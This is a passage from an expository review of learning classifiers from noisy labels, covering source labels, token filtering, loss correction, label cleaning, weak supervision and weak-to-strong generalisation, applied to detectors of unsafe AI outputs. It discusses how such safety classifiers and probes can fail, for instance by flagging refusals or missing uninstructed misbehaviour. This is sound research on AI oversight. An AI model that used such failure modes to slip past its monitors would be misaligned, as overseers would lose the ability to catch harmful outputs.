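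Verhoeven and colleagues also read 157 articles to check the labels. They judged 30 to be non-credible, and 26 of those came from publishers rated "questionable" or "conspiracy". A publisher's rating therefore helps predict whether an article is credible, but many articles from unreliable publishers are unobjectionable.

### When source labels work

Source labels can be useful even if most of the items with one label are mislabelled. For *Collecting a Large Scale Dataset for Classifying Fake News Tweets* (2021), Helmstetter and Paulheim classified 65 Twitter accounts as untrustworthy and 46 as trustworthy, then labelled 401,414 tweets according to the account that posted them. In a sample of the tweets labelled "fake", only 15% were fake news, 40% were real news, and the rest were unclear or not news.

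Helmstetter and Paulheim tested the classifiers on 232 tweets. Half were false tweets that journalists at the fact-checking site PolitiFact had identified, all from accounts outside the training data. The other half were the most similar tweets from the trusted accounts, which made it hard to tell the classes apart by topic. Using only the tweet, the best classifier had an F1 score of 0.77. With information about the account, such as how often it posted, the best score was 0.90. They compared this with training on the 232 tweets themselves, always testing on tweets left out of training. The best scores were then 0.78 without account information and 0.89 with it, so training with about 400,000 source labels worked roughly as well as training with about two hundred better labels.

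Half of the test tweets were false, so calling every tweet fake would give an F1 of 0.67. The real test tweets also came from accounts in the training data. Helmstetter and Paulheim removed those particular tweets before training, but the classifier was still trained on many other tweets labelled "real" from the same accounts, which probably helps it most when its inputs include account details. The 0.77 is the more reliable result, and it corresponds to classifying about 78% of the test tweets correctly.

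The labels worked as well as they did because real news appeared under both of them. If 40% of the 110,787 tweets labelled "fake" were real news, about 44,000 tweets had the wrong label. The trusted accounts supplied about 291,000 tweets labelled "real". If nearly all of those were real news, only about 13% of the real news was mislabelled. When both kinds of account tweet the same story, most copies are labelled "real", and the classifier can learn from the majority.

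This works only if the classifier cannot distinguish the copies. If untrustworthy accounts have a recognisable style, real news in that style always has the wrong label, which keeps the classifier's error from falling below a certain level.

### From labels on documents to labels on words

Source labels worked better still in an experiment on medical text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) wanted to keep medical knowledge out of a language model by removing medical text from its training data. They trained classifiers to decide whether each token (a word or piece of a word) was medical. Each document is a source, and its tokens are the items.

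Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activations into separate features, such as "references to health". They labelled a token "medical" if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated one. As a cheaper alternative, they used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to label whole documents or sentences, and copied each label to every token inside.

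Classifiers trained on the copied labels were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens. Rathi and Radford also used them to filter training data for language models of up to 521 million parameters. The filters removed medical knowledge almost as well as the one trained on token labels, although the difference was greater for larger language models.

Averaging probably explains this result too. A word like "the" appears in both medical and non-medical documents, so its wrong labels in medical documents are countered by correct ones elsewhere. "Catheter" appears almost only in medical documents, so its labels are nearly always right. Rathi and Radford also used linear probes, partly because these are less likely to learn misleading patterns. Linear probes are simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations.

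They then tested whether a classifier could become more accurate than its own training labels, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained weak classifiers on the activations of a 13-million-parameter model, used them to label new text, and then trained stronger classifiers on those labels using a 224-million-parameter model. The strong token classifiers were more accurate than the weak ones that had labelled their data, but the strong document classifiers were consistently less accurate than the weak ones that had labelled theirs.

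Rathi and Radford do not establish why. A weak token classifier may mislabel a word in some contexts but not others, so that many of its errors cancel out. A weak document classifier gives one label to a whole text, and its errors may be concentrated in recognisable kinds of document, such as biology papers that mention disease. A classifier for unsafe outputs also labels whole texts, so the result for documents is more relevant.

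Rathi and Radford also studied random errors, but in the finished filter and not in the classifier's training labels. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They flipped a share *r* of its decisions at random, which raised the error rate to

0.11(1 − *r*) + 0.89*r*

and then trained language models on the filtered text. Flipping 10% of decisions, for example, gives an error rate of about 19%. Small increases made the filter much less effective at first, and further increases mattered less.

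This experiment measures how filtering errors affect what a language model learns. A language model can pick up medical knowledge from the few passages a filter misses, so even rare misses matter. A classifier may be less sensitive to random errors in its training labels, and classifiers tolerated many of them in the image experiments of the previous section. Rathi and Radford also found that a poor filter could still work if they lowered its threshold to remove nearly all the medical text, along with some harmless text. The language model then had to be large enough to learn what it needed from the remaining text.

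### Treating the source as a group

Copying a label to every item ignores that the label describes a group. Multiple-instance learning is a family of methods for data where only the groups, called "bags", have labels, and the items in them, called "instances", do not. In the classic version, a bag is positive if at least one instance is positive, and negative otherwise. This describes an unreliable website better than copied labels do, because it allows most of the site's articles to be accurate.

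Suppose a classifier gives three articles from an unreliable site scores of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.9. If the scores are independent probabilities, the chance that at least one article is unreliable is

1 − (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.91

The group's label is "unreliable", so the training penalty is −ln 0.91, or about 0.09. If each article were given the group's label, the classifier would be trained to call all three unreliable. The penalty would then be −ln 0.05 − ln 0.1 − ln 0.9, or about 5.4, nearly all of it from the two articles that may be accurate.

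Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, use this approach to detect harmful answers from models that read both images and text. The answer is the bag and its tokens are the instances, since a harmful answer also contains many harmless words. Their classifier reads a vector *h*ᵢ of internal activations for each token, gives the token a weight *a*ᵢ, and combines them into a summary of the answer:

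*z* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ

The weights add up to 1, and an extra training penalty encourages the classifier to concentrate them on a few tokens. The classifier then predicts from *z* whether the answer is harmful. The training labels come from language models that judge the answer itself, so they do not depend on the topic of the question.

Multiple-instance learning corrects for harmless items in a positive bag, but it does not prevent shortcuts. If every article from unreliable sites has a certain kind of byline and no article from reliable sites does, a classifier can match every bag label by flagging the byline. The method works best when positive and negative bags differ only in the property that matters. It also doesn't add labels, so a developer who has rated 111 accounts and treats each account as a bag has only 111 labels to learn from.

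### Source labels for model outputs

A developer who wants to detect unsafe outputs can make the same kind of label in several ways. The most obvious is the topic label from the chemistry example, which marks every answer to a dangerous question "unsafe". The developer could also label outputs by source dataset, for instance marking everything from a collection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) as unsafe and everything from a set of ordinary requests as safe. Or they could instruct a model to misbehave and label everything it writes as unsafe.

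Topic labels don't teach a classifier to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, because they do not depend on the answer. Suppose someone asks how to make a poisonous gas from household products. One model refuses and warns that mixing cleaning products can be fatal. Another gives ingredients, quantities and steps. Both answers get the label "unsafe". If the classifier also receives the question, it can predict the label from the question alone, so training does not require it to use the answer.

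If the classifier reads only the answer, topic labels can teach it that refusals are dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer collects 10,000 answers to dangerous questions and 10,000 answers to everyday questions. The first set contains 9,000 refusals and 1,000 harmful answers. The second contains 100 refusals and no harmful answers.

| Kind of answer | Number | Labelled "unsafe" by topic | Truly unsafe |
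|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 9,100 | 99% | 0% |
| All other answers | 10,900 | 9% | 9% |

A classifier that looked only for the wording of refusals would give refusals a score of 0.99 and everything else 0.09. It would agree with 95% of the labels but miss every harmful answer. Most real news in the Twitter data had the right label, because trusted accounts tweeted it too. Refusals have no comparable source of correct labels, since models rarely refuse everyday questions.

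A labelling function that marks obvious refusals as "safe" would remove many of these errors but miss other harmless answers. Li and Zhan divide answers to dangerous questions into refusals, answers that caution the user or cite the law, and harmful answers. When they plotted a model's internal activations, answers to harmless questions were clearly separate from all three. A classifier trained on topic labels can therefore easily learn to tell harmless questions from dangerous ones, but it needs to tell harmless answers to dangerous questions from harmful ones.

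Labelling by dataset also lets a classifier tell the collections apart by any differences in prompt length, formatting or the model that wrote the answers. Verma found the same problem with Reuters. The collections may also define their labels differently, as with the two meanings of "malicious" in the data that Mishra and colleagues examined.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by instructing models to misbehave and asking the same questions with and without the instruction, so that the topic no longer predicts the label. But some models will ignore the instruction, and their harmless answers will have the wrong label. Instructions are a particular concern for probes that read a model's activations, because a probe could learn to detect any traces of the instruction in those activations and then miss a model that misbehaves without being instructed to.

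The checks from news research also work for outputs. A developer can train a classifier on the questions alone. If it predicts the labels as well as a classifier trained on both questions and answers, the labels probably contain little information about the answers. The developer can also hold out entire datasets, the equivalent of a source-disjoint split. But the held-out answers need clean labels, because a classifier that flags every refusal would still score well against topic labels. Ideally, the held-out set would include a harmful and a harmless reply to the same question.

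## Once some clean labels exist, is the noisy corpus still worth having?

A developer needs some clean labels anyway, because mistakes the classifier learned from its training set won't show up on a test set that contains the same mistakes. Suppose the chemist has supplied a few hundred. The developer could train on those alone, or use them to correct for mistakes in the crowd labels. The noisy corpus helps most when some class has only a handful of clean examples. On several standard text tasks, its advantage shrank to about a percentage point or less once there were 50 clean labels per class. Researchers disagree about how typical those tasks are.

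### Correcting the training penalty

Suppose the chemist checks 500 answers that crowd workers have already labelled. The counts below are invented, and the brackets give each count as a share of its row.

| | Crowd label "unsafe" | Crowd label "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 90 (0.9) | 10 (0.1) | 100 |
| Truly safe | 80 (0.2) | 320 (0.8) | 400 |

The table gives the two flip probabilities: ρ₊ is 0.1 and ρ₋ is 0.2. Loss correction builds them into the training penalty, which is also called the loss. The classifier still produces a score *s*, its estimate of the probability that the answer is truly unsafe. The training program converts this into the probability that a crowd worker would call the answer "unsafe":

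0.9*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.7*s*

It then computes the usual penalty from the converted score and the crowd label. After training, the developer drops the conversion and uses *s* itself.

If crowd workers marked a fifth of a group of harmless coursework answers "unsafe", ordinary training pulls the scores of these answers towards 0.2, because that fits the labels best. With the correction, the best fit is *s* = 0, because the converted score is then already 0.2. The correction also makes individual wrong labels matter less. If the classifier gives a mislabelled answer a score of 0.05, the penalty falls from −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to −ln 0.235, or about 1.4.

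The clean labels are needed only to estimate two numbers, so a few hundred can be enough. The rarer class limits the precision. With 100 unsafe answers, the standard error of ρ₊ is 3 percentage points. If only 4% of the 500 answers were unsafe, ρ₊ would be estimated from 20 answers, with a standard error of about 7 points.

A single table can hide a systematic mistake, though. Suppose 100 of the 400 safe answers are refusals, and the crowd workers marked 65 of them "unsafe", along with 15 of the other 300. The table is the same as before, but the corrected classifier now gives refusals a score of about 0.64, because 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.64 is about 0.65, so it still calls them unsafe. A separate table for refusals would reduce their score to 0, but the developer would have to know that refusals are a problem and have enough clean labels to measure it.

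Loss correction also cannot fix topic labels, because they do not depend on the answer and the converted score is 1 for any value of *s*.

### Combining both kinds of label on chest X-rays

Zhu and colleagues use flip probabilities to change the labels themselves. Their method first trains a classifier on the noisy data to estimate the probability that each answer's noisy label is positive. With the flip probabilities above, an answer is more likely unsafe than safe if this estimate is above 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55. The method assigns a corrected label only if the estimate differs from this threshold by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.1, it labels answers with estimates above 0.65 "unsafe" and those with estimates below 0.45 "safe".

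For answers that are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, the developer can ask an expert to label them, or the training program can draw a new random label for each one in every epoch, using the estimated probability that the answer is truly unsafe. An answer with an estimate of 0.6 would be labelled "unsafe" in about 60% of epochs, which keeps the classifier from becoming certain about a label that is itself uncertain.

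Zhu and colleagues tested this on 26,684 chest X-rays. A program had extracted noisy labels from medical records, and radiologists had later checked the images for signs of pneumonia. The two sets of labels disagreed on 12.6% of the images. The researchers used about 18,700 images with noisy labels and 2,700 with clean ones, and kept the rest for testing.

| Training labels | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
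| Clean only | 0.504 | 0.815 |
| Noisy only | 0.373 | 0.863 |
| Both, with random labels for uncertain images | 0.565 | 0.860 |
| Both, with expert labels for uncertain images | 0.572 | 0.867 |
| Clean labels for every training image | 0.574 | 0.870 |

Combining the two sets gave a much higher F1 than using either alone, and nearly as high as having clean labels throughout. But by AUROC, the classifier trained only on noisy labels already ranked images about as well as those trained on both sets, so its low F1 probably came mostly from a badly placed threshold. The equation predicts this, because if the flip probabilities are the same for every item in a class, the noisy probability always rises with the true one, and correcting for the noise changes the scores but not their order. A developer who used the clean images only to choose a better threshold might have gained nearly as much.

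Correction is harder when the error rate varies from item to item, because we then have to use the clean set to estimate how the errors depend on content. In one simulation of this kind, a classifier trained on 1,000 clean labels had an error rate 12.8 percentage points above that of the best possible classifier. Combining clean and noisy data without further expert labels reduced the gap to 7.5 points. With 2,000 clean labels, the gap was 3.0 points without the noisy data and 2.8 with it, so the noisy data barely helped.

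### Reweighting and cleaning

Reweighting keeps the noisy labels but gives some examples more influence than others. Methods such as L2R (learning to reweight) choose the weights that make the classifier do best on the clean set. If the clean set contains refusals labelled "safe", a training step on a refusal that crowd workers marked "unsafe" makes the classifier worse on the clean set, so that example should get little or no weight, and a refusal they marked "safe" should get more. The clean set has to include refusals for this to work.

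A label-cleaning network learns to predict the right label from the wrong one. In *Learning From Noisy Large-Scale Datasets With Minimal Supervision* (2017), Veit, Alldrin and colleagues built one for Open Images, a collection of about 9 million photographs. An automatic system had given each photograph several labels from a list of 6,012, and 26.6% of the labels it assigned were wrong. People had checked the labels on a further set of images, and the researchers used about 40,000 of those images as clean data.

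Their model has two parts that share the same image features. The cleaning network reads the features *f* and the whole list of noisy labels *y*, and computes a correction *g*, which the model adds to the original labels:

cleaned labels = *y* + *g*(*y*, *f*), limited to between 0 and 1

The cleaning network learns from the 40,000 checked images. The second part, an ordinary image classifier, then learns from the cleaned labels of the other 9 million. Because the cleaning network takes the image as well as the labels as input, it can learn to correct mistakes that depend on what the image shows. "Coconut", for example, can refer to a drink, a fruit or a tree, and the automatic system may be wrong about only one of them.

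Veit and colleagues compared the cleaning network with noisy-then-clean training, in which a network trained on the noisy labels continues training on the clean ones. Average precision over all labels was 83.8% with noisy labels alone, 85.9% with noisy-then-clean training and 87.7% with the cleaning network. When every class counted equally, noisy-then-clean training was slightly worse than using no clean labels, at 61.5% against 61.8%, and the cleaning network reached 62.4%. Many of the 6,012 classes had very few clean examples, and the network trained on noisy and then clean labels overfitted to them. A safety classifier with two classes would have less of this problem.

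The cleaning network helped most in classes where 20% to 80% of the labels were false. Where nearly every label was false, the clean set contained hardly any true examples. Topic labels can be that inaccurate. For example, if a model refuses nine in ten dangerous requests, a clean sample of its answers will contain few harmful ones.

### Finding and relabelling suspect items

A developer can also have an expert check the labels that are most likely to be wrong. Networks usually learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so if a network's predictions for an item keep differing from its label during training, the label may be wrong.

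Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared about two dozen ways to turn this idea into a ranking, using image and tabular data. The most consistent method averages the network's predicted probabilities over all training epochs, then subtracts the given label's average from that of the most likely alternative. The researchers assumed that a specialist would check as many items as there were errors and always relabel them correctly, then counted the errors left among the unchecked items.

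With 20% random errors on CIFAR-10, the most consistent method missed about 7% of the errors. On data with real labelling errors, it missed between 13% and 35%. In Clothing1M, where 38% of the labels were wrong, about 11% would still be wrong after the specialist had checked more than a third of the collection. One likely reason is that real errors follow patterns, and a network that has learned a systematic mistake predicts the same wrong labels, so the errors go undetected.

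Checking is also expensive. If 30% of the developer's 62,500 crowd labels were wrong, the chemist would have to check 18,750 answers, but the $5,000 budget covers only 600. Detecting label errors can help choose which answers an expert should see, but it cannot clean a corpus of this size without an automatic way to correct the labels.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, automate both steps without any clean labels. Their program, Relabeler, first compares each item's label with those of the most similar items. It trains a classifier on the items whose labels agree with their neighbours', and uses that classifier to clear some of the remaining suspects. For each item still under suspicion, it chooses the label *y* that maximises

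P(*y* given the item) × P(the observed label, given the item and *y*)

The first factor is the classifier's prediction. The second is like the table of flip probabilities, but another network estimates it separately for each item.

Nguyen and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels in several datasets, with some items more likely to be mislabelled than others. Relabeler reduced the share of wrong labels to 1.7% in a set of headlines labelled as clickbait or not, and to 6.8% in AG News, a set of news articles on four topics. In a set of source code with two classes, 19.9% of the labels were still wrong, and only a third of Relabeler's changes were correct. An earlier method roughly doubled the number of wrong labels in the source code set.

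The method depends on similar items having the same label. This holds for news topics, but two pieces of code can be almost identical and still belong to different classes. Unsafe outputs may be more like code, since changing one quantity or reagent can turn a useless answer into a dangerous one.

### The case for using only the clean labels

The methods above all aim to get more from noisy data. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023; not the team that studied X-rays) asked whether this was worth the trouble. They re-tested weak supervision on eight English datasets. Four involved classifying text (news topics, film reviews, business reviews and question types), two involved relations between things named in a text, such as a chemical and a protein, and two involved finding names.

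The noisy labels came mostly from labelling functions. One function for film reviews votes "positive" if the text contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented". Another votes "negative" if it contains a phrase such as "than this" or "than the film". When functions disagree, the majority wins, and an item gets no vote if every function abstains. Majority votes were right for 74% of the film reviews, 81% of the news articles and 55% of the chemical relations.

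Zhu and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning on these labels with four more elaborate methods. One was L2R. Another, COSINE, repeatedly retrains a classifier on its own confident predictions. Earlier studies had reported good results for such methods, but had used clean validation sets, in some cases with thousands of examples, to choose the training settings and decide when to stop. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the clean validation labels with noisy ones, the trained classifiers were barely more accurate than the labelling functions. Choosing the settings at random worked about as well. (This last option was not open to L2R and one other method, which need validation labels of some kind.)

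This fits Toner and Storkey's finding that noisy validation labels can guide early stopping if the most common label for each kind of item is right. Labelling functions often break that condition. For example, every negative review that mentions a talented cast gets the same wrong vote in both the training and validation sets.

A developer who needs clean labels anyway could train on them. Zhu and colleagues found that this worked better than COSINE on most tasks once there were about 10 clean labels per class, even though COSINE also had thousands of noisy labels and used the same clean ones for validation. With fewer than five per class, COSINE was better. On AG News, however, the better method at 20 labels per class still depended on how the researchers fine-tuned the model. On OntoNotes, a task with 18 types of name, direct training needed 400 clean sentences, though this was only 0.3%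 of the number with noisy labels.

The comparison is a little unfair to the noisy corpus, because COSINE never trained on the clean labels. Zhu and colleagues therefore also tried training on the noisy labels first and then on the clean ones. When each method could continue training on the clean labels, plain fine-tuning matched or beat L2R and COSINE on every task, with much less compute. A developer who wants to use both kinds of data should try plain fine-tuning first.

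In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results but disputed the wider conclusion. The accuracies they reported on five of the tasks show how quickly the advantage of noisy data disappears.

| Task | 5 clean labels per class: clean only | 5 per class: noisy, then clean | 50 per class: clean only | 50 per class: noisy, then clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 77% | 82% | 88% | 87% |
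| Business reviews | 77% | 92% | 95% | 94% |
| Film reviews | 63% | 79% | 87% | 89% |
| Question types | 60% | 82% | 91% | 91% |
| Chemical relations | 42% | 57% | 71% | 74% |

Adding the noisy corpus raised accuracy on film reviews by 16 points with 10 labelled reviews (five per class) and by 2 points with 100.

Zhu and colleagues also tested which clean labels are most useful after noisy training. Performance was best when about half of the clean labels contradicted the noisy ones, and dropped substantially when more than 70% matched them. The classifier learns little from a clean label that repeats the noisy one, and such labels may reinforce its mistakes. For the chemistry classifier, this suggests that the clean set should include plenty of refusals and harmless answers whose noisy label is "unsafe".

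### Harder tasks and the crossover point

Zhang and colleagues argue that the eight datasets were too easy. Most had few classes of similar size, and ordinary readers could do most of the labelling. They built a benchmark, BoxWRENCH, with more classes, rarer classes and tasks that need expert knowledge. For each task they plotted accuracy or F1 against the number of clean labels and looked for the crossover point, where training on clean labels alone catches up with the better of two methods that also use noisy labels. One method trains on the noisy labels and uses the clean ones for early stopping. The other is noisy-then-clean training.

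The crossover point was below 200 labels on four of six old tasks. It was above 1,000 on two of the new ones: Banking77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types, and Amazon31, which sorts product reviews into 31 categories. On Claude9, clean labels alone had still not caught up when the researchers ran out of them at 200. In this task (unrelated to Anthropic's models), a classifier identifies eight kinds of unfair term in sentences from websites' terms of service. More than 90% of the sentences have no unfair term and belong to a ninth class.

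| Task and measure | Clean labels | Clean only | Noisy, then clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, accuracy | 250 | 0.571 | 0.752 |
| | 1,000 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| Amazon31, accuracy | about 360 | 0.660 | 0.685 |
| | about 1,450 | 0.736 | 0.743 |
| Claude9, macro-F1 | 50 | 0.165 | 0.345 |
| | 200 | 0.347 | 0.582 |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the separate classes, so a rare kind of unfair term counts as much as the majority class. With 200 clean labels, the noisy labels made a large difference to finding unfair terms. The two Claude9 classifiers still had almost the same accuracy, 91.3% and 91.4%, because calling every sentence fair would also score over 90%.

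Counting labels per class resolves much of the disagreement. A thousand labels for Banking77 is only 13 for each of its 77 classes, close to the level at which Zhu and colleagues found that direct training starts to do better. In Claude9, 200 randomly chosen sentences contain fewer than 20 unfair ones, or about two of each kind, and Zhu and colleagues found that noisy labels help when there are fewer than five clean examples per class.

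A late crossover point can also make a small advantage look important. On Amazon31, clean labels alone do not catch up until well after 1,000 labels, but by about 1,450 the gap is less than one percentage point. A developer would learn more from the size of the gap at the number of labels they can collect than from the crossover point.

Another problem is that the crossover analysis does not count the labelled examples used to write the labelling functions. For Banking77, the people who wrote the 209 functions first read 250 labelled examples. With the functions and 250 clean labels, accuracy was 75.2%. Adding those 250 examples to the clean-only classifier's training set would have given it 500 labels, and its accuracy with 500 was also 75.2%. At that point on the curve, the functions improved accuracy about as much as the labels used to write them would have.

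The same objection is weak for Claude9, because the law graduate student who wrote the functions used only 24 examples. With those functions and 50 clean labels, the classifier did as well as one trained on 200 clean labels alone. The functions contained legal knowledge that the student would otherwise have had to convey by labelling sentences one at a time.

The quality of the labelling functions also affects the result. For the chemical relations task, Zhang and colleagues revised an existing set with help from a doctoral student in neuroscience. For instance, they stopped the keyword "not" from matching words like "notable" and accounted for the distance between the chemical and the protein in the text. The share of majority-vote labels that were correct rose from 55% to 63%. Measured by F1, the crossover point moved from about 800 clean labels to about 1,600, although the improvement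 in accuracy was smaller.

How the votes are combined can matter just as much. On Claude9 with 200 clean labels, noisy-then-clean training had a macro-F1 of 0.582 with majority votes and 0.557 with Snorkel, which estimates how reliable each labelling function is. With FlyingSquid, another method, the score was 0.352, hardly better than using no noisy labels.

Developers can also reuse labelling functions, a practical advantage that isn't reflected in the crossover point. Zhang and colleagues translated Chinese and Japanese voice-assistant requests into English and labelled them with existing English functions. Training on clean labels alone took more than 1,000 examples to match this approach.

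### Which tasks resemble detecting unsafe outputs?

Zhu and colleagues showed that earlier studies overstated the value of weak supervision because they gave it clean labels that the simple alternative could have trained on. They also showed that elaborate methods add little when a model is trained on noisy labels and then on clean ones. Zhang and colleagues showed that some tasks need more than a few dozen clean labels, especially when the important classes are rare.

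Claude9 is the closest match to unsafe-output detection because most of its items are harmless, recognising the others takes expert knowledge, and harmless and harmful sentences discuss the same subjects. If 4% of a model's answers are unsafe, the 600 randomly chosen answers that the chemist labels will include only about 24 unsafe ones. That may be enough to train on directly for one narrow rule about chemistry. If a broader policy divides them among eight kinds of harm, each kind will have about three examples, and a noisy corpus could help a great deal. The developer could also search for more unsafe answers to label instead of sampling at random, which would make the noisy corpus less necessary.

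The Claude9 result does not justify using just any noisy corpus, though. Its labelling functions labelled individual sentences, and unfair terms often use standard legal wording that a keyword can catch, whereas practical help with making a poison has no standard wording. Topic labels don't indicate whether an answer is unsafe, so the classifier would have to learn nearly everything about the difference between a recipe and a refusal from the chemist's labels. The chemical relations task, where better labelling functions made the noisy data useful for longer, is a better comparison for topic labels.

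Claude9 is also a single dataset with very few clean labels, and even the better classifier's macro-F1 was only 0.582. It shows that noisy labels can help with a rare class, but it doesn't show how many clean labels would make them unnecessary.

Both studies used models that are small by 2026 standards, mainly RoBERTa and other relatives of BERT, with somewhat over 100 million parameters. Larger models could move the crossover point in either direction. They usually need fewer clean examples to learn a task, which favours discarding the noisy corpus. But Zhu and colleagues found that models with more pretraining were better at learning the true pattern from noisy labels. When Zhang and colleagues switched to SciBERT, a model pretrained on scientific papers, the crossover point for chemical relations rose.

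Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, on 250 test items per task without training it. It did poorly on Claude9 and on chemical relations. The labelling functions it wrote covered more items than the human-written ones on most tasks, but were less accurate. On Claude9, the votes from GPT-4o's functions were right 15% of the time, compared with 91% for the law student's. Language models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

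A developer can measure the crossover point for their own model and task by training on 75, 150, 300 and 600 clean labels, each time with and without the noisy corpus, and comparing the results on a separate clean test set. If the results with and without the corpus have converged by 600 labels, the corpus is no longer useful. If they are still far apart, it is worth keeping, and the gap gives a rough idea of how many more clean labels would replace it.

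## How should a fixed labelling budget be divided?

Noisy labels usually cost money too, so paying crowd workers leaves less for experts such as chemists. The best division depends on the size of the budget. In the main experiment on this question, noisy labels alone worked best for small budgets, clean labels alone for large ones, and a mixture for those in between.

### Buying labels at two prices

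Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, priced a clean label at 1 unit and a noisy one at 0.1. They used a fictitious unit because they had in mind tasks where one expert label might cost hundreds of dollars or more. They used standard language tasks with known answers, such as reading comprehension and questions about social situations, converted into yes-or-no questions.

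Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on 8,000 correctly labelled examples of each task, then used it to produce the noisy labels. The clean labels were the datasets' own answers. Mallen and Belrose then trained Llama-3 8B, a model 16 times as large, first on the noisy labels and then on the clean ones. Both stages used early stopping, and the held-out labels counted towards the budget.

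For each budget, they tried different mixtures and recorded the most accurate result. The table gives averages over three tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

| Budget (units) | Best accuracy | Noisy share of the labels | Noisy share of the money | Accuracy with clean labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% | 100% | at most 56% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | about half | at most 63% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% | 80% |
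| 4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% | 87% |

The shares of money follow from the prices. The first three figures in the last column come from a second set of results, in which noisy labels cost half as much as clean ones. The options there also included buying only clean labels, so the best result was at least as good as that.

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. The smallest budget is in the quantity-dominant regime, where it buys either 65 clean labels, which are too few to teach the model much, or 650 noisy ones, which are right often enough to improve it. The budget of 257 units is in the mixed regime. Half of it buys about 1,200 noisy labels, which take the model close to the best it can do with labels of that quality. More would add little, so the other half is better spent on about 135 clean labels. The largest budget is in the quality-dominant regime, where it buys enough clean labels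 to train the model almost fully and noisy ones add nothing.

The boundaries are approximate. At 1,025 units, the mixture was only 2 points better than clean labels alone, about as much as results varied between repeated runs. When Mallen and Belrose averaged over five tasks instead of three, clean labels alone were best at that budget. The results also depend on price. When noisy labels were half the price of clean ones, the best accuracy at 257 units fell from 77% to 63%.

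### How a model can become more accurate than its labels

The noisy labels were useful partly because of weak-to-strong generalisation, which also appeared in Rathi and Radford's experiment with medical tokens. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the idea at OpenAI as a way to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small "teacher" model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger "student" on the teacher's labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

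(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. The likely reason is that a pretrained model has already learned much of what the task requires, so the labels only have to indicate which distinction to use. A model trained on many chemistry textbooks may already represent whether a text gives workable instructions, and labels that are usually right can be enough to identify that distinction.

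Students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, although larger students copied fewer errors. Burns and colleagues expect that a student with unlimited noisy labels would imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. On the language tasks, using clean labels instead of noisy ones to decide when to stop training increased the recovered share by about 10 percentage points. On a task closer to judging AI outputs, predicting which of several chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

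To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term didn't help Mallen and Belrose, whose student was much smaller than GPT-4. Burns and colleagues had also found it slightly harmful for smaller students.

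### When the student does not improve on its teacher

Teachers are less useful when they label unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than the teacher. In a test on text, a teacher trained on Indian medical exam questions scored 25.7% on American ones. Its student scored slightly higher, at 27.6%, but the same student model reached 36.4% with correct labels. Crowd workers used to judging insults and threats would face a similar change if the developer asked them about chemistry.

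A labeller's accuracy does not determine how much a student model can learn from its labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for linear students trained on squared error. Such a student copies the labeller's errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the labellers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second, because in the second it can represent the labellers' largest error.

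Li and Cai also show that a developer cannot always tell from unlabelled data which labeller is better for the student, because two situations can look identical without clean labels but require opposite choices. The number of clean labels needed to choose depends on how many labellers the developer is comparing, not on the size of the student. So a developer with several sources of noisy labels could train a classifier on each and compare the classifiers on a modest clean set.

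Buying more noisy labels can make the student worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses simplified regression models and finds conditions under which the student improves on its teacher only if the number of noisy labels falls within a limited range. Under other conditions, more labels always help.

Selecting the more reliable labels can recover most of the accuracy lost to labelling errors. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) describes a small network trained to predict from a teacher model's internal activations whether each of its labels was right. The researchers trained this network on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, applied it to five others, and kept the labels it rated most reliable. One teacher was right on 43.1% of questions. Its largest student model scored 73.8% without training, 74.7%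 after training on randomly chosen teacher labels, 80.9% with the selected labels and 81.2% with the same number of correct labels.

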